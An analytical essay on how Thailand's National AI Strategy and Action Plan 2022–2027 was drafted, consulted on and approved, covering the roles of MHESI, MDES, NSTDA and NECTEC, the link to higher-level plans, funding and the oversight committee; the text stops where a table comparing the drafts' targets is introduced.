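# How Thailand's National AI Strategy and Action Plan 2022–2027 was drafted, and the part played by NECTEC

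## Why Thailand wanted a national AI strategy, and what it approved

Thailand's National AI Strategy and Action Plan 2022–2027 (the Plan) is the country's first national strategy for artificial intelligence. The cabinet approved it on 26 July 2022. The Ministry of Higher Education, Science, Research and Innovation (MHESI) began drafting it, and the Ministry of Digital Economy and Society (MDES) joined later. The National Electronics and Computer Technology Center (NECTEC), a state research centre under MHESI, helped them. The Plan's Thai title translates as the National AI Action Plan for Thailand's Development and gives the dates in the Buddhist calendar, B.E. 2565–2570.

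NECTEC's notice of the approval gives the vision as follows: by 2027 Thailand will have an effective ecosystem for developing and applying AI, to the benefit of the economy and people's quality of life. By "ecosystem" the drafters mean a chain that runs from digital infrastructure, through the companies that turn a technology into a service, to the people who use it, along with policies that encourage all of them, such as investment incentives. In October 2020 the drafters still had a higher ambition, for Thailand to be a leading country in AI by 2027, according to the slides in *กลยุทธ์และทิศทางการขับเคลื่อนปัญญาประดิษฐ์เพื่อการพัฒนาประเทศไทย* (2020) ("Strategy and direction for driving AI for Thailand's development") from NECTEC's parent body, the National Science and Technology Development Agency (NSTDA). Unlike a leading position, an effective ecosystem does not depend on what other countries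 do, and it is easier to claim.

The vision has three goals: to build up people and technology, to make the economy grow, and to have an effect on society and the environment. The full draft of January 2022, MHESI and MDES's *แผนปฏิบัติการด้านปัญญาประดิษฐ์แห่งชาติเพื่อการพัฒนาประเทศไทย* (2022), details five strategies for meeting them. The first strategy is on ethics and law, and under it government is to write guidelines, standards and legislation for AI and explain the subject to the public. The second is on infrastructure, including a centre for linking large data sets, a national platform offering AI tools, and more high-performance computing. The third is on people, which the draft calls the most important component, and provides for training at every stage of life, scholarships and work with foreign experts. The fourth is on research, divided between applied projects for chosen industries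 and core technology that suits Thai language and culture, partly so that the country can import less. The fifth is on adoption in government and business, and includes "sandboxes" where companies can try out products under relaxed rules.

The drafters planned eight pilot projects for the first phase (2022–23), with an emphasis on infrastructure. The second phase (2024–27) is for spreading AI more widely. *Thailand's AI strategy to boost economic and social wellbeing*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site written from inside the drafting team, names the three sectors that come first: government services, food and agriculture, and health. Seven others, from education to manufacturing, follow in the second phase. NSTDA's slides already put the same three sectors first in October 2020, so at least this choice did not change in the redrafting.

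### The institutions

MHESI is responsible for universities and public research. NECTEC is a centre of NSTDA, a research agency under MHESI. MDES is responsible for digital policy. Its policy office, the Office of the National Digital Economy and Society Commission (ONDE, now known in English as BDE), serves a commission that the prime minister chairs. The Office of the National Economic and Social Development Council (NESDC), the state planning agency, is outside both ministries and answers to the prime minister. The two ministries had to send their plan through the NESDC before it went to the cabinet, and they revised the January 2022 draft in response to its comments.

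Each ministry already had responsibilities involving AI. MHESI's policy for 2020–2027 contained a programme called "AI for All", meant to develop the country's workforce. MDES led a national reform to move government services onto digital systems, which included setting up model "intelligent organisations" that would use AI and large data sets. A plan from either ministry alone would have covered only part of the field and encroached on the other's responsibilities.

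Thai AI research began in the early 1990s, largely with work on the Thai language, and the first national-level project was on machine translation. According to Asia Society, NECTEC's direct involvement in the early 2000s led to research plans that served as roadmaps and drew in more universities. One result of Thai language research was Vaja, a Thai and English text-to-speech program that more than 70 state hospitals have used for tasks such as registering patients.

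By 2020 NECTEC also had a general platform, AI for Thai, which offers ready-made AI services to companies and public bodies. Its uses, according to NSTDA, include recognising food in photographs, transcribing video, running chatbots, spotting parasites in images, identifying diseases of rice leaves, reading CT scans and predicting sugarcane yields. Several of these serve local needs that a foreign supplier might not address. NSTDA itself ran ThaiSC, a supercomputer centre open to researchers, government and private firms.

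In the slides, NSTDA presents AI for Thai and ThaiSC as the country's examples of AI infrastructure. The plan's second strategy calls for a national AI platform and more high-performance computing. NSTDA was already supplying both kinds of infrastructure when it helped write the plan, so it knew the need first-hand and also stood to gain.

### Why an AI plan had to be a level-3 plan

A cabinet resolution of 4 December 2017 sorts the plans that come before the Thai cabinet into three levels. Level 1 contains only the 20-year National Strategy for 2018–2037. Level 2 translates that strategy into the National Economic and Social Development Plan, master plans on 23 subjects, the national reform plans and a security plan. Level 3 contains the more specific plans, which are the operating plans of government agencies and plans called "action plan on" followed by a subject.

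The first two levels consist of named documents, none of them an AI plan, so a new plan for one technology could only go in at level 3. Its Thai title follows the official wording for that type, an action plan "on artificial intelligence". According to MHESI and MDES, a level-3 plan exists to support the levels above it, or because a law or an international obligation requires it. They justify theirs on the first ground, so they had to show how it would help fulfil existing plans. They do this target by target, over about thirty pages of the draft.

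A chain of cause and effect connects projects in the AI plan to the National Strategy. A project (X) contributes to a master plan (Y), which serves part of the National Strategy (Z). For instance, a project on analysing medical images supports the master plan on health, under its heading for coping with new diseases, and that master plan serves the National Strategy's aim of developing the population. A project on AI legislation supports the master plan on law and justice, which serves the National Strategy's reform of public administration. These links affect funding because the master plans bind the agencies concerned, and agencies must draw up their annual budgets to match.

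Some of the links are strained. The two ministries assert, without explaining how, that their five strategies serve every target of the special master plan for recovery from Covid-19, whose indicators include the unemployment rate and an index of poverty. The procedure probably encourages such claims, because drafters have more reason to assert a connection than to leave one out.

The higher plans also covered AI. The National Strategy names it as a means of making industry more competitive, and the master plan on future industries has a sub-plan for "digital, data and AI" businesses, with a target of 5 per cent average growth in each five-year period. But Thailand had no document about AI alone, with its own projects and an organisation to carry them out.

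### The drafters' case for acting

The drafters' most specific evidence was a foreign ranking, the Government AI Readiness Index (the readiness index), in which the British consultancy Oxford Insights scores governments on how prepared they are to use AI in public services. Thailand fell from 56th of 194 countries in the 2019 edition to 60th of 172 in the 2020 edition, or from about the top 29 per cent to the top 35. Part of the fall may come from a change in what Oxford Insights measured. NSTDA shows the 2019 results under four headings, and "vision", the heading that counted against Thailand in 2020, is not among them.

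The article on the OECD site reports that Thailand scored zero on vision, while MHESI and MDES write that the country "has no score yet". Both say this is because the government had no AI strategy to assess. In their summary, the ministries attribute Thailand's 60th place "in part" to the missing strategy, but in the body of the draft they call it the cause without qualification. They also note that Thailand scored more than 60 out of 100 on data, and conclude that the country could enter the age of AI without much difficulty.

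As an argument for a strategy, this is somewhat circular. If the zero came from having no published plan, then publishing any plan would remove it, whatever its quality. The drafters seem to have been aware of this, since they list filling the gap in Thailand's readiness on vision among the Plan's benefits.

The other numbers specific to Thailand are estimates of what it would lose by not planning. NSTDA's slides put these losses at more than 19 billion baht for business, 14 billion for the public and 2 billion for the state. The estimate for business covers modern production and the ability to compete, the estimate for the public covers quality of life and preparation for future careers in technology, and the estimate for the state covers national competitiveness and dependence on imported technology.

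These figures are weak. NSTDA gives no method or period, so a reader cannot tell whether the losses are annual or spread over many years. It says only that it "adapted" the figures from a newspaper article and from material by Thailand Science Research and Innovation, a public research funder, and the Artificial Intelligence Association of Thailand. MHESI and MDES later cite the same article for a forecast by the consultancies Accenture and Frontier Economics of how much AI could add to economic growth, which suggests that the "losses" may be forgone gains. The third category is literally "the country", which ought to contain the other two, yet it has the smallest figure. The two ministries omitted these estimates when they set out the reasons for a plan in January 2022.

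They relied instead on a wide range of borrowed forecasts. From the accountancy firm PwC they took the figure of 15.7 trillion dollars that AI might add to the world economy, and from Accenture the prospect that Singapore's growth rate could rise from 3.2 to 5.4 per cent. None of this measures what a Thai strategy would achieve. The figures on jobs come closer to home. The Thailand Development Research Institute, a policy institute, counted about 8.3 million Thai workers in occupations at high risk from AI, meaning those with a better than 70 per cent chance of replacement, and more than half of these workers had no more than a lower secondary education. (Asia Society reports the same estimate as 8.3 million people who "will be replaced", which turns a risk into a certainty.)

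Thailand also had the example of other governments. By the drafters' count, the European Union and 27 countries had published AI strategies, including Singapore, and 21 more besides Thailand were preparing them, including Malaysia. The drafters also listed five difficulties at home: too few skilled people, weak core technology, little use of AI in industry, an incomplete system of support, and unsettled questions of ethics and law. The five strategies address these almost one for one. This seems to me the soundest part of the case, because it would hold even if Thailand had never appeared in a ranking.

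### Whether a fall in the ranking set it off

The article on the OECD site, *Thailand's AI strategy to boost economic and social wellbeing*, gives the readiness index a much larger role. Its writers recall that they had followed the ranking for a while, pleased that Thailand was ahead of most of Southeast Asia, until the country dropped in 2021. When they looked for the reason, they found the zero for vision, which led them to the idea of a coordinated strategy. They describe this as a decisive moment.

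A drop in 2021 cannot have prompted the idea of a strategy, because MHESI's working group received its commission in late 2019 and the article itself mentions a first draft from 2020.

The year may be a mistake. The result described, a lower rank and a score of zero for vision, matches the 2020 edition, which NSTDA was already using in its slides that October. But the drafting had begun before that edition too, so the drop could not have prompted it. The edition MHESI could have known at the outset was that of 2019, which ranked Thailand 56th, and NSTDA's slide on it has the words "no AI strategy" under governance. The index may well have helped to start the work, then, by showing that Thailand lacked a strategy rather than through any fall in rank.

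The fall in rank probably mattered more in the next stage. MHESI took its draft to MDES in September 2020 and needed a second ministry, and eventually the cabinet, to take it up. A worsening rank with one obvious remedy would have helped it make the case. The two ministries continued the work through a joint committee that dates only from February 2021, and for people who joined then, the drop would indeed have been there from the start.

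On the original decision, MHESI and MDES record only that the research minister handed the task down as policy. In its policy statement of July 2019, a few months earlier, the government had already mentioned the need to develop and apply AI. The timing makes that statement a plausible origin, though no one involved names it as the cause.

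## Writing the draft and consulting on it, 2019–2021

### The working group and its reading

In December 2019 the research minister, Suvit Maesincee, assigned an MHESI working group to write a national AI strategy. According to the January 2022 draft by MHESI and MDES, its members were two public research funding units (one for industrial competitiveness, the other for training people and developing universities), the policy office NXPO, NSTDA, the Artificial Intelligence Association of Thailand and a consortium of universities working on AI. All of them did research, funded it or made policy for it. The group included no regulator, no business federation and none of the ministries that would later have to use AI.

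NSTDA's slides of October 2020 date the start of the work a month earlier, to November 2019. Both dates could be right if the group began before the minister formally assigned the task. The bibliography of the January 2022 draft is consistent with an early start. It lists a survey of AI patents worldwide by NSTDA's information service, dated 2 December 2019, though NSTDA may have made the survey for another purpose.

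The group began by reading the Thai plans that a new strategy would have to fit, from the 20-year National Strategy to the national education plan. It then read the literature on AI technology, the firms that develop or use it, and Thailand's readiness. The bibliography gives access dates for most of the web sources, and nearly all fall between 22 January and 29 June 2020.

Their findings on Thailand were mixed. Thai researchers had published 2,908 papers on AI between 2009 and 2018, which put the country 33rd in the world and close to Singapore and Malaysia. People were scarcer. One study put the demand for workers in AI and related fields at 38,465 in the Eastern Economic Corridor alone, a special development zone, while the country's universities produced 14,987 graduates in information and communication technology in 2018. (The comparison is rough, because engineering graduates can fill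 some of these jobs too.)

The drafters also considered which technologies Thailand should buy and which it should build. They wanted the country to develop its own Thai-language processing, as well as methods that can work with the little data available on dialects, minority languages and rare local diseases. As long-term aims they proposed "machine consciousness" and computing modelled on the brain, so that technology made by Thais would imitate the friendliness of Thai service.

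### What the drafters took from foreign strategies

The drafters' review of other countries' strategies relied heavily on *Building an AI World*, a comparison by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). CIFAR covered the European Union and the 27 countries that had published a strategy, and divided their policies into eight areas: scientific research, AI talent, skills for the future of work, industry, ethics, data and digital infrastructure, AI in government, and social inclusion.

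It then scored each strategy from 0 to 5 in each area for "specificity". A score of 4 or 5 means the government set out concrete measures, possibly with funding. A 2 or 3 means it set out broad aims without specific measures, and a 1 means it only acknowledged the area's importance. The scores don't measure whether a government carried out its strategy.

Clustering the scores gave three groups. Most European strategies were both broad and specific. China, Russia and Sweden covered many areas in less detail. Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and Canada concentrated on research and development and left out much else. Singapore, for example, scored 5 for research, talent and industry, 1 for ethics and 0 for everything else.

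The Thai drafters chose to cover all eight of CIFAR's areas. Towards the end of the January 2022 draft, they list for each area what Thai agencies already do, what more the state should do, and which of the Plan's projects would help. The weakest match is inclusion, for which they cite little more than a platform for reducing poverty and a later project on community data for tourism. Inclusion was also among the areas with the fewest specific measures abroad.

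In their review, the two ministries write that the United States concentrates on industry, among other areas, but it scores only 2 out of 5 for industry in their own table. NSTDA's slides, which use the same data, do not contain this mistake.

The influence of the OECD AI Principles, a set of recommendations to governments, is much harder to trace in the draft than CIFAR's. *Thailand's AI strategy to boost economic and social wellbeing*, an article on the OECD site, credits the principles with "a key role" in the design. As evidence, it matches the Plan's aims to the principles on building human capacity and on international cooperation, but almost any national AI strategy would match those. The two ministries give examples of the policy documents they consulted at the start, and the only international one is the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. The principles may well have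 shaped the part on ethics, which the article describes as partly based on them.

The drafters compared the target industries of nine countries and found health and education most often, followed by security, transport and cybersecurity, and then agriculture and the environment. Thailand also put health first, but it moved agriculture and government services up alongside it and left education for the second phase. The drafters argued for special support in fields where Thailand was already strong or where many of its people earned their living, and added that the country held the data in these fields. This argument applies more obviously to farming than to government services.

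The drafters also compared foreign budgets, which ranged from 15 baht per person a year in Canada to 382 in Taiwan, or 574 in Singapore if spending on supercomputing and networks is included. They converted the figures at exchange rates from 29 November 2020, so they were still adding to the review after they had begun consulting on the text.

### Interviews in place of a workshop

MHESI had meant to write the strategy at a workshop with people from every sector concerned, but Covid-19 prevented it. The working group instead used interviews, small meetings and questionnaires to ask executives and other stakeholders for their views while it put together a complete draft with a vision, strategies, indicators and a structure for running the plan. The group's own member organisations then commented on the draft, and the group revised it.

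This is the least documented part of the consultation. In their account, MHESI and MDES do not say how many people were interviewed, how many questionnaires were returned, what the answers were, or whether anyone disagreed with the group. The change of method also meant that organisations such as banks, hospitals and ministries could not argue with one another about priorities, as they could have at a workshop, so the drafters had to weigh the questionnaire answers themselves.

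### Why MHESI needed a second ministry

On 18 September 2020 the working group took its draft to MDES. The ministry's permanent secretary (its most senior civil servant), Ajarin Pattanapanchai, took part, as did ONDE, the Digital Economy Promotion Agency (depa) and the Digital Government Development Agency. MHESI wanted to report on its work and discuss how they could jointly submit the plan to the cabinet and carry it out as a national plan.

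The drafters' review of other countries' strategies contains an argument for such a partnership. They found that an office under the prime minister wrote Singapore's strategy, the State Council wrote China's, and a council drawn from industry, universities and government wrote Japan's. Canada gave the job to CIFAR, a research institute, and the drafters observe that this choice clearly went with a strategy focused on research. MHESI's working group resembled the Canadian arrangement, but it was trying to write a plan that also covered law, industry and public services.

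MHESI brought a finished draft and the research behind it, links to universities and research funders, and NSTDA's supercomputing service. MDES had responsibilities that a research ministry lacked. ONDE ran a digital development fund and the government's central cloud, where public bodies could already use some AI services. Depa supported digital start-ups and housed an institute that advised public bodies on using large data sets. MDES's side of government had also led the work on Thailand's first AI ethics guidelines, drafting them with Mahidol University and Microsoft Thailand, according to Asia Society. The Plan needed both ministries' resources because its infrastructure projects include a supercomputer for AI and a marketplace for AI services on the government cloud. MHESI could have written these projects into a plan on its own, but it could not have instructed MDES's agencies to carry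 them out.

The two sides met again on 8 October to discuss the content and how to work together, and on 12 October they made a first round of changes and prepared to consult more widely. NSTDA's slides are dated 8 October but cite comments made on 14 October, so someone must have updated them later. The slides give two versions of the first strategy's title, one mentioning only society and ethics and the other adding law and regulation, as in the January 2022 draft. Law and regulation may therefore have been added to the title at about the time MDES joined, although the slides do not show who asked for the change.

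### The October consultations

Three larger meetings followed within about two weeks. The first, on 14 October, was a workshop for 40 people, mainly from the two ministries' agencies and the private sector. They included the state telecoms companies CAT and TOT, the Thai Bankers' Association and the Digital Council of Thailand. The second, on 26 October, was a 41-person meeting between the drafters and nine digital industry associations, including those for software, e-commerce, start-ups and programmers. The third, a workshop on 29 October, was the largest, with 73 people. It brought in the ministries that would have to use AI, including public health, education, energy and commerce, along with the Bank of Thailand, the Thai Chamber of Commerce and university presidents. The planning agency NESDC also attended, and more than a year later the ministries revised the draft to meet its comments.

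These figures add up to 154 attendances, though the number of different people may be lower. The total also includes the drafters' own side, since NXPO, depa, NECTEC and the research funding unit for competitiveness had people at all three meetings.

The team probably worked throughout 2020, using questionnaires and interviews in the earlier months and holding workshops only near the end. This would fit both accounts of the consultation. The OECD-site article says the team worked "throughout 2020", holding workshops with government agencies and meeting the private sector. The two ministries say that the pandemic ruled out the original workshop, but their chronology has two workshops and a meeting with business associations, all in October. By then MHESI had a full draft, so people at the workshops could comment on the plan but had not helped to decide its outline.

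Most of what the participants said is unknown. The two ministries list who came and how many, and record that the drafters used the comments to improve the text. Only one change is tied to a particular meeting. On 14 October, the participants resolved to call the document a "national AI master plan" instead of a "strategic plan". In its slides, NSTDA also credits comments from that day as one source for a list of business uses of AI, but doesn't show which uses the participants suggested. The drafters later gave up the ambition of making Thailand a leading country in AI, but it is not known whether anyone at these meetings had objected to it.

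The general public was absent, and the attendance lists show no organised civil society groups, such as trade unions, consumer groups, or organisations of patients or farmers. The lists also omit the Ministry of Labour, although the risk to jobs was part of the drafters' case for a plan, and the Ministry of Justice, although one of the five strategies is about law. The earlier questionnaires may have reached some of these bodies, but MHESI and MDES mention only government bodies, academic experts, the private sector and business associations in their summary of whom they consulted.

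The omission is awkward because the drafters did not follow their own advice when preparing the plan. In their review of ethics policy, they write that the state should support public participation at every stage of making rules on AI ethics, including discussions between experts and ordinary people.

Asia Society describes a similar gap in the separate work on the ethics guidelines, where the consultations involved only selected academics, officials and company representatives. It cites the philosopher Soraj Hongladarom, who argues that the guidelines favour industry over the protection of the public. His criticism does not cover the Plan and could not be extended to it without examining the Plan's text, but the two consultations involved much the same kinds of people.

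### The joint committee

Staff of the two ministries revised the draft after the October meetings, discussed it again on 7 December, and then prepared a master plan for 2021–2027 and a shorter plan of urgent work for 2021–2022. The partnership got a formal body only after this work, on 19 February 2021, when MHESI issued an order setting up the joint working committee, with the permanent secretaries of both ministries as co-chairs.

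The committee met on 25 February and 2 April, and MHESI and MDES list no further meetings before the plan was submitted for approval in June. Two meetings are too few for a committee to write a plan of this length, so the ministries' staff probably wrote it and the committee's members commented. This fits the ministries' statement that they revised the drafts in line with the committee's opinions.

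In April the document's name changed again, from "master plan", which participants had chosen in October, to "action plan on artificial intelligence". The ministries give no reason, but the planning rules suggest the name was changed because master plans belong to level 2 and this was a level-3 plan.

Three policy bodies then approved the plan. A committee on digital infrastructure, chaired by MDES's permanent secretary, approved it on 16 June 2021. The National Digital Economy and Society Commission, chaired by the prime minister, Prayut Chan-o-cha, approved it on 14 July, and the national policy council for higher education and science, chaired by a deputy prime minister, Don Pramudwinai, did so on 19 July. Asia Society mentions this council's approval without a date and calls the document a draft master plan for 2021–2027. It is probably referring to the July decision and using the plan's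 older name. Much of the plan's first year had passed by then, and the ministries later moved the start to 2022, shortening the plan from seven years to six.

Comparing NSTDA's slides with the January 2022 draft suggests that the plan's outline was largely settled by October 2020. The three goals, five strategies, ten sectors and two phases are all in the slides. Some lines of work changed. The slides include one on using 5G networks to support AI and another on security systems for AI, but neither appears as a separate line in the later summary. The summary includes cooperation with foreign researchers, which is not among the slides' lines of work on training. The drafters also made the vision more modest and revised the targets. MDES's arrival therefore seems to have affected who would carry out the plan more than how it was organised.

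### Who held the pen

There is good evidence that NSTDA helped write the draft. It belonged to the original working group, and the January 2022 draft credits it with several pieces of analysis. NSTDA adapted CIFAR's scores into the comparison table of foreign strategies and drew the chart comparing Singapore, China, the United States and Japan. An "NSTDA research team" also compiled the table of research topics for Thailand, which is organized by sector and proposes flagship projects for most sectors. That table bears directly on what the state might fund, and NSTDA, with about 160 researchers in AI-related units by the drafters' count, was an obvious candidate to do some of the work.

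NECTEC's role is less clear. The two ministries list its parent agency, NSTDA, as a member of the 2019 working group, but do not list NECTEC separately. The October 2020 attendance lists, for the preparatory meeting on the 12th and all three consultations, name NECTEC but not NSTDA, so NECTEC was probably acting for the whole agency. The meeting on the 12th is the most informative about its role because the two ministries made their first joint changes to the text there. MDES sent its permanent secretary's office, ONDE and depa. The others present were the AI association, some academic experts and NECTEC, the only public agency on the list from MHESI's side.

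This indicates that NECTEC was present when the draft changed, but it does not identify a writer. In their account of the steps, the ministries name four people: Suvit, who commissioned the work, Ajarin, who received the draft at MDES, and Prayut and Don, who chaired the bodies that approved it. None of them is likely to have drafted the text. The ministries identify the co-chairs of the joint committee only by their posts, and they name no one from NECTEC or NSTDA. The article on the OECD site does not identify a writer either, since it uses "we" throughout without explaining who that is.

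NSTDA supplied some of the material, but much of the evidence on Thai publications, patents and research centres comes from a study by the AI association, another member of the working group. The documents do not show which organisation wrote the first version of the strategies, projects and targets. NECTEC may have written a large part of them, or it may mainly have supplied analysis and technical advice for a text that NXPO or others put together.

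## Cabinet approval and the bodies that run the Plan

### The planning agency's review

By July 2021 three policy bodies had approved the plan, including a commission chaired by the prime minister. The cabinet took another year to approve it, although, according to MHESI and MDES, the research minister had forwarded the plan on 22 June 2021 under a letter marked "most urgent".

The plan still had to go through the NESDC, the state planning agency. On the cover of the January 2022 draft, the ministries describe the text as revised in line with the NESDC's comments and give the date 12 January 2022, which in the Thai wording could refer to the comments or the revision. Their chronology of the drafting stops just before the review, so it doesn't show what the agency asked for or what the ministries changed in response.

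While preparing the text for the NESDC and the cabinet, the ministries made one change to the plan, shortening it to six years and delaying its urgent phase by a year. They may have done this without prompting from the NESDC, since 2021 was already coming to an end.

The NESDC probably paid most attention to how the AI plan fitted the higher ones, since it had written one of the level-2 documents that the AI plan had to support, the Twelfth National Economic and Social Development Plan. If so, it did not check strictly, because two oddities survived the revision. The Twelfth Plan's dates are 2017–2021, so on paper it had expired before the AI plan's first year began. The ministries also give the special master plan on Covid-19 the dates 2017–2021, which cannot be right because they describe it a few lines later as covering the next two years.

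### How high-performance computing fits the higher plans

High-performance computing is an example of how the ministries linked their proposals to the higher plans. It comes under the Plan's second strategy, on infrastructure, which they linked to the National Strategy as follows:

| Level | Document | What it is meant to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National Strategy: aim of competitiveness, heading on infrastructure | Joint research by companies, universities and leading foreign institutions; faster use of data science and AI in production and services |
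| 2 | Master plan 7, on infrastructure, logistics and digital systems | A better ranking for the competitiveness of Thailand's infrastructure |
| 2 | Sub-plan of master plan 7, on digital infrastructure | More people able to use the internet |
| 3 | The AI plan's second strategy | Computing, storage and data exchange for AI systems |

The top and bottom of this chain are reasonably consistent. The ministries claim that the second strategy will help with productivity, research spending and national competitiveness. They leave out the National Strategy's other indicator for this aim, on national income and its distribution, which they include for the other four strategies.

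The connection to the sub-plan is weak, because the sub-plan's only target is internet access, which a supercomputer does not provide. The ministries seem to have noticed this. For sub-plans on other subjects, such as research, they write that the AI plan helps to reach the target, and they list indicators that will show it. For this one, they write only that the second strategy fits the sub-plan's development guidelines, and they list no indicators. One of those guidelines is to have large data centres of international standard, which is probably why they thought computing was relevant.

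MHESI and MDES also place the second strategy under master plan 23, on research and innovation, which is a better fit. One of its sub-plans aims to provide more of the modern scientific infrastructure the country needs, and the ministries list investment in AI infrastructure among the indicators. Each extra link, even a poor one, gives agencies another reason to ask for money.

### The cabinet meeting of 26 July 2022

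The cabinet approved the Plan six months after the January draft, and the ministries seem to have rewritten little of it in that time. NECTEC's notice of the approval lists the same five strategies and nine targets as the January draft, except that the target on competitiveness now includes a figure in baht. The projects under these strategies and targets could still have changed. A copy of the January text on the World Bank's document site has 23 February 2022 in its file name, so that version was probably still in circulation six weeks later.

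The January cover names both ministries as the plan's presenters, but NECTEC did much of the explaining at the cabinet meeting. Its executive director, Chai Wutiwiwatchai, attended to explain the plan to ministers, as did members of the joint working committee, including Kalaya Udomvitid, NECTEC's deputy executive director, and Kusumaporn Sompong, whose post NECTEC does not give.

This is the clearest evidence of NECTEC's standing in the process. In the record of the drafting, NECTEC appears only on attendance lists, but here the two most senior NECTEC people named in the notice explained the plan to the government. NECTEC is unlikely to have sent them to explain a text they did not know well, though they may not have written it. NECTEC also had an obvious reason to mention its own staff in the notice, and officials from MDES may have been there too.

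### What the approval meant for money

NECTEC does not mention a sum of money, conditions or comments from other ministries. The approval most likely gave agencies a basis for budget requests and left the amounts to each year's budget, as with the master plans above the AI Plan.

Early spending was modest. By August 2023, a year into the Plan, the state had spent 1.29 billion baht on AI research and development, according to NSTDA, and AI start-ups had received 639 million baht in investment. NSTDA does not separate new money from what research funders would have spent anyway. The research funding comes to a little under 20 baht per person, close to the 15 baht a year that the drafters found for Canada and far below Taiwan's 382.

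The journalist Yong, in *Thailand approves US$770 million to drive AI adoption*, cites local reports that the National AI Board later approved a much larger sum, 25 billion baht for the fiscal years 2026–2027. This is about 180 baht per person a year, which would put Thailand well above Canada and at roughly half of Taiwan's level. The comparison is rough, because the new figure covers a whole framework for AI development and the earlier one only research. Still, substantial funding seems to have come towards the end of the Plan's six years, long after the first phase that the drafters had called urgent.

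### The committee

MHESI and MDES had proposed a national committee and a secretariat to run the Plan. The committee would set policy, oversee the work and decide which support measures were suitable. The secretariat would have its own office and be mainly responsible for carrying out the committee's business.

The ministries wrote that the committee "might" appoint subcommittees to develop the rest of the field, in which they included centres of excellence, a network for sharing knowledge, digital companies that bring technology to users, a regulator, and investors. One centre of excellence would act as a hub, doing research and coordinating the others at universities and in the regions. The ministries do not name the hub in their summary, but NECTEC would have been an obvious candidate.

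The regulator is an odd inclusion in this list. Under the Plan's first strategy, the ministries ask for an agency to enforce AI law and an independent body, set up with the private sector, to promote appropriate use. A regulator would have started from a weak position if it relied on a subcommittee whose main task was to promote AI.

The National AI Committee first met on 8 December 2022, more than four months after the cabinet approved the Plan and near the end of its first year. Prime Minister Prayut Chan-o-cha chaired the meeting. In its report, NSTDA describes the committee's mandate as speeding up infrastructure, innovation and skills through cooperation between the state and business. That description omits law and ethics, the subject of the Plan's first strategy.

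The committee approved two initiatives. One was a plan to train at least 13,500 people a year, including researchers, AI developers, innovators, engineers and people in other occupations who need basic AI skills. The other was a central platform for AI services on the government's central cloud, the Government Data Center and Cloud Service (GDCC). The idea for the platform came directly from the drafters, who had wanted a national one since 2020.

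Prayut also urged agencies to involve the public, especially young people, in designing and carrying out the Plan's activities. The drafters had consulted hardly anyone outside government, universities and business. By December 2022 the strategies and targets were fixed, so the public could at most influence how agencies put them into practice.

### The shared secretariat

Two existing agencies, NSTDA and ONDE (the policy office under MDES), serve as co-secretariats, NSTDA explained at a press conference on 28 August 2023. Each ministry thus has one of its agencies in the secretariat, just as each supplied a co-chair for the drafting committee.

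NSTDA does not explain how the two divided the work, but at least the early infrastructure was based on what each already had. The AI service platform was to run on the GDCC, which ONDE operated, while researchers and companies got LANTA, a supercomputer at NSTDA. At least one subcommittee, on human resources, was active by then and had endorsed a plan for training workers in AI.

NECTEC appears in neither of NSTDA's accounts of the committee. NSTDA, its parent agency, held the formal appointment, so any work NECTEC did for the committee was on NSTDA's behalf. NECTEC's most visible role was therefore its earlier one, at the cabinet meeting.

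### Writing the Plan and benefiting from it

NSTDA helped write the Plan and later helped run it, and NECTEC explained it to the cabinet. Both organisations stood to gain from what the Plan proposed.

The gains are clearest in infrastructure. Under the second strategy, MHESI and MDES call for more of the computing that NSTDA already supplied, and for a national AI research institute. Under the fourth, they call for more AI researchers and more investment in research. They cite the small number of AI researchers at NSTDA as a sign of a national shortage, which is also an argument for giving NSTDA more staff.

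At the August 2023 press conference, NSTDA, as co-secretariat, reported on the Plan's first year and counted LANTA among the achievements. It also signed an agreement with the Department of Medical Services and the medical faculty at Ramathibodi Hospital to develop a platform for sharing medical data for AI. The public funding unit for human resources and institutional development provided the money. Both the unit and NSTDA had helped draft the Plan as members of the 2019 working group, which had put health among the first three sectors.

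This is not improper in itself. Hospitals hold the data such a platform needs, and a national AI plan that put no money into health would have been hard to defend. Thailand also had few other people who could have done the drafting, and a ministry without researchers would have had to buy the knowledge from consultants or technology companies, which have their own interests. NSTDA's long involvement was also useful because someone had to keep track of why each part was there through several redrafts.

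Self-interest can affect what drafters see as the problem, as well as what equipment they ask for. The two ministries attribute the low use of AI in Thailand to a lack of investment in major national projects, limited cooperation between the state and business, and the absence of clear national goals. An agency that runs national projects would see the matter this way. Companies might have mentioned cost, or doubts about whether AI was worth buying. The benefits that the ministries expect from the fourth strategy have a similar slant. Four of the five are more researchers, more papers and patents, more supporting organisations and more research funding. Only the fifth concerns whether anyone uses the results and becomes more productive.

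Some of the evidence suggests that the Plan was not drafted solely in the research agency's interest. It has a separate strategy for adoption, which an agency thinking only of itself would have had little reason to include. The committee put the central AI platform it approved on the government cloud, although NECTEC already had its own platform, AI for Thai. NECTEC may still have supplied services to the new platform. The draft also had to satisfy MDES, three policy bodies and the NESDC, any of which could have objected to projects that served NSTDA alone.

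The double role is harder to defend in judging results. As a co-secretariat, NSTDA announced the Plan's progress while also carrying out part of the work, and its list of achievements was generous. It listed the GDCC as a cloud established since the Plan's release, although public bodies could already use AI services there while MHESI and MDES were still drafting the Plan. An outside evaluator would have had less reason to count the GDCC as an achievement.

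### The plans that follow

Thailand has approved four strategies for draft action plans covering 2027 and 2028–2032, according to MLex's *Thailand advances national AI plans with cloud, governance sandbox strategies*. They include a National AI Cloud and an upgrade of the LANTA II supercomputer. The current Plan has five strategies and runs to the end of 2027, so the 2027 draft will overlap with its final year. The one-year plan may be meant as a bridge to the next five-year period.

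MDES's side of government now has its own planning body, the Big Data Institute, a public organisation. The institute drew up the country's first strategic plan for big data, which is also meant to increase the use of AI, and MDES proposed it, according to *Cabinet Acknowledges Thailand's First Big Data Strategic Plan*, a report by Thailand's Public Relations Department. The cabinet acknowledged the plan on 27 July 2026, when more than half of the 2025–2027 period it covers had passed.

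This probably means that NECTEC will write less of the next plans. In 2020 the draft and most of the research behind it came to MDES from the research ministry's side. In 2026 MDES could take a national plan on data and AI to the cabinet that its own institute had drafted. A National AI Cloud would also fit more naturally with MDES, which already has the government cloud, than with a research centre. NSTDA keeps a clear place in the next plans through LANTA, and NECTEC's natural role is to provide the research and technical services it already provided before the Plan existed.

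## How the targets changed between drafts, and how they turned out

Between October 2020 and January 2022, the drafters cut the Plan's targets for skilled people, public awareness and adoption, added a target for a law, and kept or redefined most of the others. The table compares NSTDA's slides on the draft master plan, the January draft by MHESI and MDES, and NECTEC's summary of the approved version.

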